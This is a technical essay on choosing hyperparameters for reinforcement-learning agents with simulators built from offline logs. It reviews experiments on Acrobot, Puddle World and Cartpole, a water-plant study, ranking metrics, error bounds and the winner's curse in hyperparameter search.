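Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning is usually justified by safety, since a fixed policy cannot learn from a mistake and so should stay where the data are. Wang and colleagues use it because their model makes up what happens after unfamiliar actions, and an engineer can learn little about the plant from a score based on made-up outcomes. Their agent therefore needs to avoid those actions in the model, but not at the plant, where it can go on learning. Sakhadeo adds a preference for caution, and would accept an agent that learns more slowly than necessary if its settings are safer.

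However, a harsh default can punish exploration heavily. Suppose one setting picks an unlogged action on 1% of its steps and another on 0.1%, and every such action ends the episode. The first agent completes a 200-step run only 13% of the time, while the second does so 82% of the time. The ranking would depend mostly on how rarely each agent departs from the operators' habits. If the operators always ran the pump on slow, and short bursts on fast would have saved energy, a setting that hardly ever tries fast would rank higher in the model. At the plant, an agent with that setting might take months to discover the saving.

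Optimism means giving unfamiliar actions a good default. The argument for it is that the deployed agent can find out what those actions do, so the engineer should choose settings that make it try them. But if the actions are dangerous, this favours settings that make the agent reckless. Wang and colleagues also describe a less obvious problem, in which an agent may find one unlogged action with a high default and return to it in every episode. The episodes become very short and the agent receives the whole return at once, so it no longer needs to work out a state's value from its estimates for later states, which is much of what it has to do at the plant. The engineer would then be selecting settings for a different and much easier task.

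Wang and colleagues expect the choice between pessimism and optimism to remain one of the largest open questions in this area. An engineer can at least run the search once with each. If the two searches pick different hyperparameters, the choice between them depends on an assumption about unlogged actions, and more runs in the same model cannot settle it.

Coblin and colleagues are cautious in a different way, judging each setting by its worst rank across their five models. This guards against choosing a setting that looks good only because of a few rows in the log, but it doesn't help where the entire log lacks data.

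### A test on Acrobot and Puddle World

Wang and colleagues collected their 5,000-transition logs of Acrobot and Puddle World by training an agent on each task until it was nearly optimal, then freezing its policy and logging what it did. The Acrobot agent needed about 100 steps to swing the pendulum up, so each log held at least 50 successful episodes. The Puddle World logs held more than 200.

The learner was Expected Sarsa, which updates its estimates of action values after each step. Its 54 candidate settings combined three step sizes, two values of momentum (which carries part of each update into the next), three exploration temperatures and three initial value estimates. According to Sakhadeo, the team chose the values so that some combinations would do well, some moderately and some badly. They ran each setting ten times in the model, for 15,000 steps in Acrobot or 30,000 in Puddle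 World. They repeated the procedure with 30 separate logs per task, choosing one setting from each. To judge the choices, they also ran all 54 settings 30 times each in the real task.

They compared the nearest-neighbour model with three alternatives:

- a neural calibration model that received the Laplacian representation as its input;
- a random choice among the 54 settings;
- a fixed policy from fitted Q-iteration, an offline method that learns action values by repeatedly fitting them to the logged reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

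The nearest-neighbour model chose settings close to the best on almost every log, whereas the neural model chose good settings on some logs and poor ones on many others. The paper is harshly critical of the neural model, while Sakhadeo's thesis reports that it still beat both random choice and fitted Q-iteration. The two accounts are compatible, but an engineer with only one log may still get a bad choice from a method that beats chance on average.

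Fitted Q-iteration performed poorly even though the team tuned the algorithm's own hyperparameters with a second log and made the deployed policy take some random actions, because it otherwise tended to get stuck.

The nearest-neighbour model also worked with an actor-critic agent, which adjusts a policy directly while a separate component estimates how well the policy is doing. Using the model to choose among 36 settings gave results slightly further from the best than with the first learner, but still better than choosing at random.

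These tasks suit the method well because their logs contain bad situations however good the controller is. In Acrobot, a poor agent only takes longer to finish, and often stays near the hanging position where every logged episode begins. In Puddle World, episodes begin at random positions, some of them inside the puddle, so even an excellent controller's log is likely to record the penalty. A well-run water plant's log may contain no comparable failures, because operators would not deliberately start with an overflowing tank.

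## What happened when the data-collection policy was varied

In the Acrobot and Puddle World test, every log came from a near-optimal controller. Wang and colleagues then varied the controller in those two tasks, and later in Cartpole, where they expected the method to fail. Changing the controller made little difference in the first two tasks. In Cartpole, the method did poorly with all three controllers they tried, and worst with the most skilled one.

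### Worse controllers and shorter logs

The team got controllers of different skill by stopping training at different levels of performance. The near-optimal controller was the same as before. In 5,000 steps, a "medium" controller reached the goal roughly half as often as the near-optimal one, and a "naive" controller much less often than that. The team also cut the medium controller's logs to 1,000 and 500 transitions. An episode in either task ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the number of episodes in a log equals the number of successes.

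| Controller | Transitions | Episodes, Acrobot | Episodes, Puddle World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 5,000 | at least 50 | more than 200 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 20–30 | 80–100 |
| Naive | 5,000 | 10–15 | 20–50 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 4–6 | 16–20 |
| Medium | 500 | 2–3 | 8–10 |

The naive controller performed poorly on Acrobot, needing between 330 and 500 steps per swing-up, while the near-optimal controller needed about 100.

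The rest of the procedure stayed the same, with 30 logs for each condition. The median deployment performance of the chosen settings hardly changed with either the controller or the length of the log. Even 500 transitions, or two to three successful swing-ups in Acrobot, were enough. Fitted Q-iteration, the offline method from the first experiment, had failed to solve either task with logs ten times as long.

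A later experiment adds some support for the short logs. Using the 500-transition logs, the team searched continuous ranges of step size and temperature instead of a fixed grid. They used random search, Bayesian optimisation (which fits a model of the scores to decide what to try next) and the cross-entropy method (which keeps sampling settings and shifts towards those that score best). All three methods did at least as well as the grid once deployed, and some of the settings they found beat the best one in the grid. They could have done worse, because a more thorough search has more chances to find a setting that looks good only because of an error in the calibration model.

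The published comparison of logs shows medians and quartiles, so up to seven of the 30 logs in a condition could have led to noticeably worse choices without changing those statistics much. An engineer has only one log, which could be one of those seven. The short logs also all came from the medium controller, so we don't know how well 500 steps from an expert would have worked.

### Why these tasks were forgiving

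Wang and colleagues attribute the result to easy exploration, since neither task requires the agent to find a rare sequence of actions and even a short log therefore covers most of what matters. The rewards probably also helped, because every ordinary row of the log in both tasks includes a penalty. The calibration model can therefore give a slow setting a poor score even if the log contains no disasters.

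The controllers also produced more useful logs than a typical operator would. The learning agents chose their actions with some randomness, and the frozen versions presumably still did, so their logs would show several different actions in similar states, unlike the logs of an operator who follows a fixed rule.

Even the naive controller reached the goal at least ten times per log. If a controller had never reached it, the model would have had no goal states, and no hyperparameter setting could have succeeded in simulation. The experiment did not test such a controller, so the paper's "largely insensitive" finding applies only to controllers that can already do the task, however slowly.

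### Cartpole, where a good log has few failures

In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. The reward is −1 for a failure and 0 for every other step. Wang and colleagues used a continuing version, in which the cart returns to the centre after a failure with the pole nearly upright, and the agent keeps learning. They also added random noise to the effect of each push.

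Unlike in Acrobot, the reward on an ordinary step carries no information about how well the agent is doing. Good and bad agents both earn 0 on each step until they fail, so their returns in the calibration model can differ only if the model reproduces the failures.

The team collected 30 logs of 10,000 transitions for each of three controllers. Sakhadeo explains that they expected the near-optimal controller to fail very rarely, so they randomised the pole's starting angle and the cart's starting position to get more failures into the data. The equivalent at a water plant would be starting with the tanks at random levels, which an engineer could hardly do.

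| Controller | Failures per log | Average steps per failure | Main kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 40–50 | 200–250 | Cart leaves the track |
| Medium | 80–125 | 80–125 | Both kinds, but more often the cart leaves the track |
| Random | 400–500 | 20–25 | Pole falls |

The learner was again Expected Sarsa, with a new grid of 54 settings: three step sizes from 0.03 to 0.3, two values of momentum, three exploration temperatures from 0.1 to 10 and three initial value estimates. According to Sakhadeo, runs lasted 50,000 steps in both the model and the real task.

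### What the models predicted and what happened

Models trained on the near-optimal and medium logs made Cartpole look far too easy. Most settings had excellent scores, and in many cases the simulated agent never failed during its run.

Zero failures is implausible, because at the failure rate in its own log, the near-optimal controller would fail 200 to 250 times in 50,000 steps. The randomised starts probably raised that rate, so the comparison is a little unfair to the controller. Still, agents that began with no training appeared to outperform the controller whose data was used to train the model.

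When nearly every setting looks excellent in the model, the engineer has very little basis for choosing among them. The settings chosen with these two models did badly in the real task, and Sakhadeo reports that the near-optimal logs led to the worst choices of all.

Of the three sets of scores, those from models trained on the random controller's logs most resembled the real results. These models also spread the hyperparameter settings over a wide range of scores. But the resulting choices were good only by comparison. Wang and colleagues describe them as "somewhat reasonable" but call the performance poor a few sentences later, and Sakhadeo adds that the model could not identify the best settings.

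The team attributes this to the random logs, which had no examples of balancing for long. The nearest-neighbour model can join rows from different parts of a log, so in principle a simulated agent could keep the pole up for longer than the random controller ever did, but only by using rows from a controller that was usually a few steps away from dropping the pole. The team suspects that this made some good settings look worse than they were, which is the opposite of the other two models' error.

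One sentence in the first version of the paper seems to contradict this account. It says that none of the dots for the random logs lie as low as those for the other two controllers, and it treats this as evidence that the other two models inflated the scores. But the figure's axis is labelled as higher is better, so low dots would be bad scores. The sentence does fit the version of the figure in Sakhadeo's thesis, which plots the number of failures and shows that the near-optimal and medium models produced runs with fewer failures than any from the random model. Most likely the team flipped the axis for the paper and forgot to update the sentence. The rest of the text makes clear that the models learned from the skilled controllers' logs overestimated performance.

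### The kind of failure mattered too

Each of the expert's logs contained at least 40 failures, so a lack of failures in the data does not explain why the expert's model had none.

The paper's appendix gives a better explanation. The near-optimal controller's failures were mostly *positional*, in which the cart ran off the track. (Sakhadeo says they were all positional.) An agent that has just started learning mostly has *angular* failures, in which the pole falls over. The controller's log therefore had many examples of positional failures, which a new agent seldom gets the chance to have, but almost none of the angular failures that a new agent has most often.

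Suppose the pole leans 10 degrees to the right and an untrained agent pushes the cart left, which makes the pole fall faster. A skilled controller would almost never do that, so the log has few or no rows for it. The closest rows with a left push probably come from moments when the pole was nearly upright. If they count as close enough for the model to use, the wrong push rescues the pole in the simulation, just as fast pumping lowered the level of the nearly full tank in the earlier example. This would explain the runs without failures, but it is inferred from how the model works, because Wang and colleagues did not trace individual simulated steps.

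Neither work explains why the expert kept running off the track. One possible reason is the discount factor, which Sakhadeo gives as 0.9. At that value, a failure 50 steps away counts for only about half a percent as much as an immediate one. A pole can fall within a few steps, so the controller has a strong incentive to keep it upright, but it has almost no incentive to correct a slow drift until the cart is close to the end of the track. The random starting positions may also have contributed by sometimes placing the cart near the end.

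The random controller's logs probably had the reverse problem. The pole fell every 20 to 25 steps, so the cart would seldom have had time to reach the end of the track. A model built from such a log can simulate how a beginner fails, but it was trained on little data about the drift that becomes the main danger once an agent has learned to balance.

The medium controller had both positional failures and falling poles, but its logs still led to poor hyperparameter choices. Positional failures were more common, so at most about 60 of the 10,000 rows in a medium log can have recorded a falling pole, compared with probably several hundred in a random log. At least with this model, a few examples of falling poles were not enough to produce good choices.

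The experiment changed both the kind and the number of failures, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference. Between the near-optimal and the random logs, the number of failures rose about tenfold, the most common kind changed from positional to angular, and the long stretches of balancing disappeared. A cleaner test would compare, say, 45 positional failures with 45 angular ones in otherwise similar logs, much as the robot-arm study described earlier varied the source of failures but kept their number constant. The best evidence that the kind mattered is the number of simulated runs with no failures at all. If the expert's log had merely contained too few failures of the right kind, one would expect the simulated beginners to fail too rarely, but not to avoid failure entirely.

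The appendix also notes that most rows in the expert's log have a reward of 0, which leaves the simulated agent little to learn from. The zero rewards can't be the main problem, though, because at least 95% of the rows in the random logs also have a reward of 0.

### How far the Cartpole result extends

Wang and colleagues suggest that many applications may not behave like Cartpole, because the problem comes largely from the task having only two modes, balancing and failing. They may be right, but a plant whose operators mainly want to avoid rare accidents looks more like Cartpole than Acrobot. If the reward also counted the energy used each minute, the plant would fall somewhere in between. Its log could then help operators tell wasteful settings from economical ones without helping them predict which settings would flood a tank.

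A plant is also unlikely to have a log of random actions, the kind of log that worked best. Logs from competent operators are more like the near-optimal controller's, but they lack the randomised starts.

The evidence for all this is thin because it comes from one task, one kind of learner and logs of a single length. The team tried an actor-critic agent on Acrobot and Puddle World but reported no such test on Cartpole. They also didn't try a much longer log from the expert, although if nearly all its failures were positional, a longer log would probably have added few examples of falling poles. They left one proposed remedy, starting the agent from a policy copied from the log, to future work.

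Using small tasks made it practical to repeat the whole procedure on 30 separate logs and see how often the method chose badly. Doing this with a large simulator would have taken a great deal of computation. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which conclusions from small control tasks matched those from Atari games. That match may not extend to conclusions about gaps in a log, and a water plant can fail in many more ways than a cart balancing a pole.

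Coblin and colleagues note that, before their work on the Drayton Valley plant, researchers had evaluated calibration models for this purpose only in simple simulations. Their study does not compare careful and careless operators, so Cartpole remains the main evidence on how a skilled controller's log can affect the choice of hyperparameters.

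## When a wrong score becomes a wrong ranking

The Cartpole models that inflated nearly every score also led to poor hyperparameter choices, but inflation alone doesn't always cause them. An engineer choosing among settings only compares their scores, so an error matters only if it is larger for some settings than for others.

### The condition for a reversal

Write $\widehat{\text{Perf}}(\lambda)$ for a setting's score in the calibration model and $e(\lambda)$ for the error in that score:

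$$e(\lambda) = \widehat{\text{Perf}}(\lambda) - \text{Perf}(\lambda)$$

The error is positive for an inflated estimate and negative for an undervalued one. If setting B is really better than setting A, the model puts A first exactly when

$$e(A) - e(B) > \text{Perf}(B) - \text{Perf}(A)$$

The right-hand side is the true gap between the settings. If the model adds 500 points to both scores, the left-hand side is zero and B stays ahead. Unequal errors also leave the ranking unchanged if their difference is smaller than the gap or favours the better setting. For example, a model that halves every setting's failures makes larger errors for worse settings but keeps all the settings in order.

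Take the three step sizes from the start, which would score 900, 890 and 400 on the plant, and three invented calibration models:

| Step size | Plant | Shifted model | Flat model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Medium | 890 | 1,390 | 1,000 | 940 |
| Large | 400 | 900 | 1,000 | 990 |

The shifted model picks the small step size, so the selection regret is zero. Its scores are still misleading if the engineer also uses them to decide whether to deploy the agent at all, because the plant will deliver 900, not 1,400.

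The flat model gives no reason to prefer any step size. The published search algorithm returns the highest-scoring setting but doesn't specify how to break ties, and many programs would take the first one in the list. A random pick would have an average regret of 170. If the scores were 1,000, 999 and 998 instead, more runs would eventually separate them, but a difference that small could easily come from errors in the model. The Cartpole models built from the skilled controller's logs came close to this case.

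Using the reversed model, the engineer picks the large step size, which gives a regret of 500. If anything, more runs do harm in this case, because they make the engineer more confident in the wrong choice.

### Two settings and two kinds of failure

An invented balancing task shows how a gap in the log can cause a reversal. Each failure costs one point. While learning, an agent with setting A drops the pole 20 times and runs off the track 10 times. With setting B it drops the pole 5 times and runs off the track 15 times. Compare a model that reproduces only the positional failures with one that reproduces only the angular ones:

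| Setting | Angular failures | Positional failures | True score | Positional-only model | Angular-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −30 | −10 | −20 |
| B | 5 | 15 | −20 | −15 | −5 |

B's true score is 10 points higher than A's. The positional-only model overestimates A's score by 20 points and B's by 5. These errors differ by 15 points, which is more than the true gap, so the model ranks A above B.

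The angular-only model picks B without accounting for how often B runs off the track. If B ran off 40 times instead of 15, its true score would be −45, but the model would still give it −5 and rank it first.

A model can rank the settings correctly without reproducing every fall. Suppose it reproduces all the positional failures and a fraction $f$ of the falls. Then A scores $-10 - 20f$ and B scores $-15 - 5f$, so B correctly ranks above A when $f$ is greater than one third. The threshold depends on how much the settings differ. If both dropped the pole equally often, a model could omit all the falls without changing the order.

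This arithmetic holds the agent's behaviour fixed. In a real simulation, an agent that never sees the pole fall has no reason to learn to keep it up, so its positional failures would probably change as well.

Undervaluing good performance can have the same effect. Suppose the 30 and 20 failures occur over 6,000 steps, with the following timing:

| Setting | First 1,000 steps | Last 5,000 steps | True score | Score in a model without long balancing |
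|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 failures | 25 failures | −30 | −55 |
| B | 18 failures | 2 failures | −20 | −68 |

B starts badly but ends up balancing for thousands of steps at a time. A random controller's log contains every kind of failure, but the pole never stays up for long. A model built from this log might get the first 1,000 steps right but then end every attempt in failure after 100 steps, whatever the setting. Both agents would then fail 50 times in the last 5,000 steps. B would lose its advantage while its bad start still counted against it, so the model would rank A higher.

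### Rank correlation and selection regret

A common way to summarise how well a model orders the candidates is *rank correlation*. Spearman's version compares each setting's rank in the model with its true rank. If there are $n$ settings without ties and the two ranks of setting $i$ differ by $d_i$, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

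The formula gives every position in the list the same importance, but the engineer deploys only the setting at the top. Consider six settings and two invented models:

| Plant score | True rank | Rank in model X | Rank in model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 890 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 880 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 870 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 400 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20 for both models, so both have a rank correlation of 0.43. But the engineer loses only 30 points by using Model X, which puts four good settings in the wrong order, and loses 500 by using Model Y.

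With more candidates, a model can have a high rank correlation and still choose a terrible setting. The Acrobot, Puddle World and Cartpole experiments used a grid of 54 settings. If a model ranked the worst setting first and the other 53 in the correct order, its rank correlation would be 0.89.

Regret can also mislead, because a poor model can pick a good setting by luck, as the angular-only model did. Regret is more informative over many logs, so the 30 logs per condition in those experiments help. An engineer with only one log would learn more from the model's whole ranking of the settings than from regret, if some of the true scores were available.

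Coblin and colleagues looked at the whole ordering of settings in their water-plant study. They plotted prediction error against learning rate, once using recorded plant data and once using the calibration model, and compared the shapes of the curves. They argue that a calibration model is useful if it preserves the order of the settings over long rollouts, which does not necessarily require accurate predictions. They leave open how much accuracy it does require.

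One of their experiments shows, on real data, an error that depends on the hyperparameter setting. They trained a prediction agent on six months of readings and built a nearest-neighbour model from the next six months. They used the model to choose a learning rate for the agent to use as it continued learning. For comparison, they replayed recorded data from periods starting one week, one month and three months after the model's data ended. Small learning rates worked well in the first period, since the plant had changed little. The smallest rates did worse in the later periods because the agent had to adapt more.

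Learning rates of roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001 scored best in the model. That range was reasonable for a plant that changes somewhat, but the model's curves did not match those for the particular periods. Starting the simulation from logged states that resembled the deployment period hardly helped, even though the team picked those states using readings from that period, which an engineer would not have in advance. Small learning rates do well on an unchanging plant and poorly on a changing one, so if the simulated plant changes too much or too little, the error in the model's scores depends on the learning rate being tested. The curves do not directly show how much accuracy an engineer would have lost by following the model.

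Their rule of judging each setting by its worst rank across five models also ignores how far apart the settings' scores are. If ten settings are almost tied in one model, a good setting may come tenth there because of a trivial difference, and that tenth place becomes its final result.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wang and colleagues proved two theorems about the effect of model errors. The first is the bound on a single learner's score from the discussion of compounding errors, $\varepsilon_r T + \varepsilon_p r_{\max}T^2/2$. The agent's policy keeps changing as it learns, and it changes differently in the model than on the plant. The proof handles this by treating the whole learning process as one *history-dependent policy*, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen so far and gives the probability of each next action. This rule is the same in the model and on the plant, even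 though the agent's experiences differ.

The proof then works backwards from the last step. At that step only the reward can be wrong, by at most $\varepsilon_r$. At a step with $k$ more to come, the model may also send the agent to the wrong state. The most this can affect is all the reward still to be earned, $k\,r_{\max}$, so the step adds at most $\varepsilon_r + \varepsilon_p k\,r_{\max}$ to the error. Adding these amounts for $k$ from 0 to $T-1$ gives

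$$\varepsilon_r T + \varepsilon_p r_{\max}\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

which is slightly below the stated bound.

In the earlier example, the bound was 112,500 points, but the total reward was at most 15,000. Even with perfect rewards, the theorem rules nothing out in that example unless $\varepsilon_p$ is below $2/T$, or about 0.00013.

The second theorem concerns the choice itself. Let $\lambda^*$ be the best candidate and $\tilde\lambda$ the one with the highest average score over $n$ simulated runs. Write $U$ for the bound in the first theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, according to the second theorem,

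$$\text{Perf}(\lambda^*) - \text{Perf}(\tilde\lambda) \le 2U + r_{\max}T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

In the simulation, $\tilde\lambda$ scored at least as high as $\lambda^*$, so it can be worse on the plant only if its simulated score was too high, the score of $\lambda^*$ was too low, or both. Each score can be wrong because of the model, by at most the amount in the first theorem, and because of chance in the $n$ runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, bounds the error due to chance.

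With ten runs per setting and $\delta = 0.05$, the luck term is about 14,000 in the same example. A thousand runs would reduce it to about 1,400, but the model-error term, $2U$, would still be 225,000.

The theorem is this loose partly because it ignores the cancellation of shared errors. The fact that $\tilde\lambda$ has the higher simulated score implies

$$\text{Perf}(\lambda^*) - \text{Perf}(\tilde\lambda) \le e(\tilde\lambda) - e(\lambda^*)$$

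If the model inflates every setting's score by 5,000 points, the difference between any two settings' errors is zero. The theorem replaces this difference with the sum of two worst-case errors, so it would count the 5,000 points twice.

A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the model is nearly right for *every* state and action. Two sets of next-state probabilities can differ by at most 2, summed over all states, and this maximum occurs when they have no state in common. In the pump example, running the pump fast at a level of 95% actually raises the level, but a loose threshold made the model lower it to 89%, so the error for that state and action is 2. Because the theorem uses one value of $\varepsilon_p$ for all pairs, this single pair raises it to 2, and the first bound becomes 225 million points.

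The same proof would work with a weaker assumption that weights each pair's error by how often the agent visits the pair and how many steps remain afterwards. An uncovered pair that no agent visits would then have no effect. But an untrained agent tries strange actions mostly in its early steps, which carry the most weight because nearly all the reward is still to come.

The proof of the second theorem also has a gap, at least in the first version of the paper. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to $\lambda^*$ and $\tilde\lambda$ separately and adds the two probabilities of failure (a *union bound*). The inequality is valid for $\lambda^*$, which does not depend on the simulated runs, but not for $\tilde\lambda$, because the search picked that setting for its high score in those same runs, and a lucky setting is more likely to be picked.

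The theorem as stated does not follow from the proof given. For a finite list of candidates, the proof can be repaired by requiring that no candidate's average strays too far. This replaces $\ln(4/\delta)$ with $\ln(2|\Lambda|/\delta)$, where $|\Lambda|$ is the number of candidates. For 54 settings and $\delta = 0.05$, the luck term grows by about a third, which makes little practical difference, especially next to the model-error term.

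Wang and colleagues regard the dependence on $T$ as the more important limitation. They suggest that a better result could come from how performance varies with hyperparameters. They hypothesize that performance changes smoothly within a group of good settings and that all other settings do very badly. The model's errors would then only have to be smaller than the gap between the two groups. With scores of 900, 890 and 400, a model that cannot separate the first two can still be useful, because the third is 490 points below the second. The hypothesis fits Omi and colleagues' 160,000 training runs, in which the best quarter of settings differed by little more than chance. But the model would still have to give the bad settings bad scores, which the Cartpole models built from skilled controllers' logs mostly failed to do.

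### The winner's curse

The gap in the proof comes from the *winner's curse*, the tendency for the highest of many uncertain scores to be too high. Suppose 54 settings are equally good, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 23 points too high on average. With 200 settings, the figure rises to about 27.

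The highest-scoring setting may still be a good choice. If the errors have the same spread for every setting, it is usually still the best guess, and the engineer's only mistake is to overestimate how well it will perform.

Errors are more dangerous when they are larger for some settings than for others. Suppose a careful setting would score 900 on the plant, and the model estimates this almost exactly. Ten reckless settings would each score 850, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The highest of those ten estimates then averages about 927 and exceeds the careful setting's estimate about four times in five. Reckless settings may well have noisier estimates, since their agents stray further from what the operators did and the estimates therefore depend on fewer rows of the log.

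Some of the error comes from luck in the simulated runs. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the random seeds used for tuning can strongly affect which settings look good. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. In a calibration model, an engineer can do this with little compute by rerunning the winning setting with new seeds and using only the new score. But a setting that exploits an impossible jump in the simulator will do so again in the new runs.

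### More thorough search on the forgiving tasks

Wang and colleagues' random search, Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy method all did well compared with the grid, even though the winner's curse suggests that searching harder could make the final choice worse. In Acrobot, these methods could choose any temperature from 0.0001 to 5 and any step size up to 0.1, and in Puddle World the ranges were wider. Random search and the cross-entropy method each had 100 iterations, and Bayesian optimisation had 200.

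Their advantage over the grid was clearest in Puddle World. The continuous ranges contained better settings than the grid did, and the gain from those settings evidently outweighed any harm from extra searching.

The example with independent errors suggests why the harm may have been small. Going from 54 candidates to 200 raised the winner's expected inflation only from 23 to 27 points, so a modest real improvement would offset the increase. However, that calculation assumes errors of equal size with few extreme values. The experiment also used only Acrobot and Puddle World, where the calibration models had already produced good choices from very different logs. The team reported no such comparison on Cartpole, where a longer search among settings with nearly perfect scores would have had little basis for choosing between them except the model's errors.

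### When tuning on estimates does harm

Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, found that more hyperparameter search caused harm in a related problem. They studied one-step decisions, such as which product a shop recommends to a visitor. The log records each visitor's features $x_i$, the recommended product $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$, such as whether the visitor bought it. The aim is to learn a fixed policy from the log, and the hyperparameters control the learning.

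There is no simulator in this method. To estimate how well a new policy $\pi$ would do, they reweighted the rewards that the old policy $\pi_0$ had collected:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average, as long as the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. But it can be very noisy. If the old policy recommended a product to 1% of visitors and the new one always recommends it, each row where the old policy recommended it has a weight of 100. A log of 1,000 rows has only about ten such rows, so a few lucky sales can make the new policy look much better than it is.

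The test used synthetic data with ten actions, with 1,000 rows for training and another 1,000 for estimating performance. The search method, TPE, uses past results to pick promising settings. It tried 1,000 settings, starting with the old policy as the best so far and replacing the current best whenever a candidate had a higher estimate. The team repeated the test 25 times for each of three old policies.

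In all three cases, the estimated performance kept rising. What happened to the true performance depended on the old policy:

- When the old policy chose at random, the search found much better policies.
- When it was better than random but far from optimal, true performance hardly changed.
- When it was near-optimal, the search ended with a policy significantly worse than the one it had started from.

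A search that starts near the optimum can make performance much worse but only slightly better, which must account for part of the difference. Still, an engineer who saw only the estimates would have believed that all three searches had succeeded.

The search method mattered too. With the near-optimal old policy, TPE found settings with higher estimated performance than random search did, but their true performance was worse. For the intermediate policy, Saito and Nomura plotted how much each method's candidates were overrated and found that TPE tried heavily overrated settings more often. TPE favours settings similar to those that scored well earlier, so if those scores were high because of errors, it tends to try more overrated settings.

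Their theory explains both halves of the result. Let $\hat\theta$ be the setting with the highest estimate and $\theta^*$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat\theta)] \ge V(\theta^*) \ge \mathbb{E}[V(\hat\theta)]$$

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for $\theta^*$, which is right on average. The second holds because no setting is truly better than $\theta^*$. So, on average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the best performance any setting can achieve, while its true performance is at most that high. The first inequality depends on unbiased estimates, which a calibration model does not provide. If the model's estimates are too low for every setting, even the winner's score may be too low.

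They also show that the regret splits into three parts: how far the search fell short of the highest possible estimate, how much more the estimates overstate the performance of the chosen setting than that of the best one, and a term that does not depend on the choice. The second part is the difference in errors from the reversal condition, $e(\tilde\lambda) - e(\lambda^*)$. The split holds even when the estimates are biased. A better search method reduces only the first part and may increase the second.

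The harm may be smaller for an agent that keeps learning at a water plant and can recover from a poor start. However, Saito and Nomura's estimates were right on average before selection, which we can't assume of a model built from a log with missing failures.

They proposed two corrections. One ranks settings by a cautious lower limit on their performance, calculated from the spread of the weighted rewards. The other mixes the new policy with the old one, and relies more on the old policy if that policy keeps beating the candidates. Together, the corrections prevented the search from ending significantly below the near-optimal policy, though they slowed it when the old policy was random. With the near-optimal policy, the lower limit contributed a 1.6% improvement and the mixing contributed 23.6%.

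The lower limit would be easy to copy in a calibration model, using the spread of scores across runs. It would guard against lucky scores, but not against failures missing from the log. If the pole never falls in simulation, every run scores a perfect 0, so the spread is zero and the lower limit is also a perfect 0.

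## Checking the simulator before trusting its ranking

The Cartpole models built from skilled controllers' logs showed little sign of a problem, because their scores were high and runs without a failure all agree. An engineer therefore has to examine the simulator itself to decide whether to trust its ranking. Coblin's thesis compares four ways of doing this. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they reveal about a ranking, and adds a direct test of whether the model can fail at all.

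| Check | What it can detect | Is the log enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Bad forecasts for logged actions | Yes |
| Distribution of visited states | Rollouts that get stuck or drift away | Only for the old controller's behaviour |
| Impossible transitions | Moves that break known rules | Yes, if someone knows the rules |
| Agreement of sensitivity curves | Misranking | No, it needs the settings' true performance |
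| Danger-limit test | A model that cannot fail | Yes, if someone knows what the bad action does |

A sensitivity curve plots performance against a hyperparameter. Comparing the simulator's curve with the true one is the only check here that measures misranking directly, but an engineer who already has the true curve has little need for the simulator.

### Prediction error

To measure prediction error, start the model in a recorded state, give it the recorded actions and compare its predictions with what really happened. Over $K$ recorded sequences, the root mean squared error at step $t$ is

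$$\text{RMSE}_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert s_t^{[k]} - \hat s_t^{[k]}\rVert^2}$$

where $s$ is the recorded state and $\hat s$ the predicted one. A held-out part of the log is enough for this.

Coblin tried the measure on a version of Acrobot in which every episode lasts 500 steps. Each log held 200 episodes from an agent that was still learning. Coblin used the logs to build two kinds of neural network and two kinds of nearest-neighbour model, and added a static model that predicts the pendulum will never leave its starting position. The static model is useless as a simulator, but its error was about the same as the other four models' errors.

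Coblin then trained a network on episodes of only 50 steps, which are too short for the pendulum to move far from its starting position. The network's rollouts looked quite unlike real ones, yet its prediction error was slightly lower than that of a network trained on 500-step episodes.

Acrobot is chaotic, so a tiny error soon makes even an excellent model's trajectory diverge from the real pendulum's. Suppose a reading has variance $\sigma^2$. A model that always predicts the reading's average has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. A model that swings exactly like the real pendulum, but with unrelated timing, has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$, because its own variation adds to the pendulum's. Its root mean squared error is therefore about 41% higher, even though it is a much better simulator.

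Measuring error in the Laplacian representation, where distance reflects the number of steps between two states, did reveal the static model's flaws. Coblin does not report this measure for the network trained on short episodes.

Looking only one step ahead avoids the timing problem, but a low one-step error does not guarantee a useful model either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task called TwoRoom. Their one-step errors, relative to assuming that nothing moves, were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116. When the goal was near, planning succeeded more often with the more accurate models, at rates of 78%, 84% and 94%. When the goal was further away and the planner had a larger budget of steps, the rates were 80%, 14% and 26%, so the least accurate model did best.

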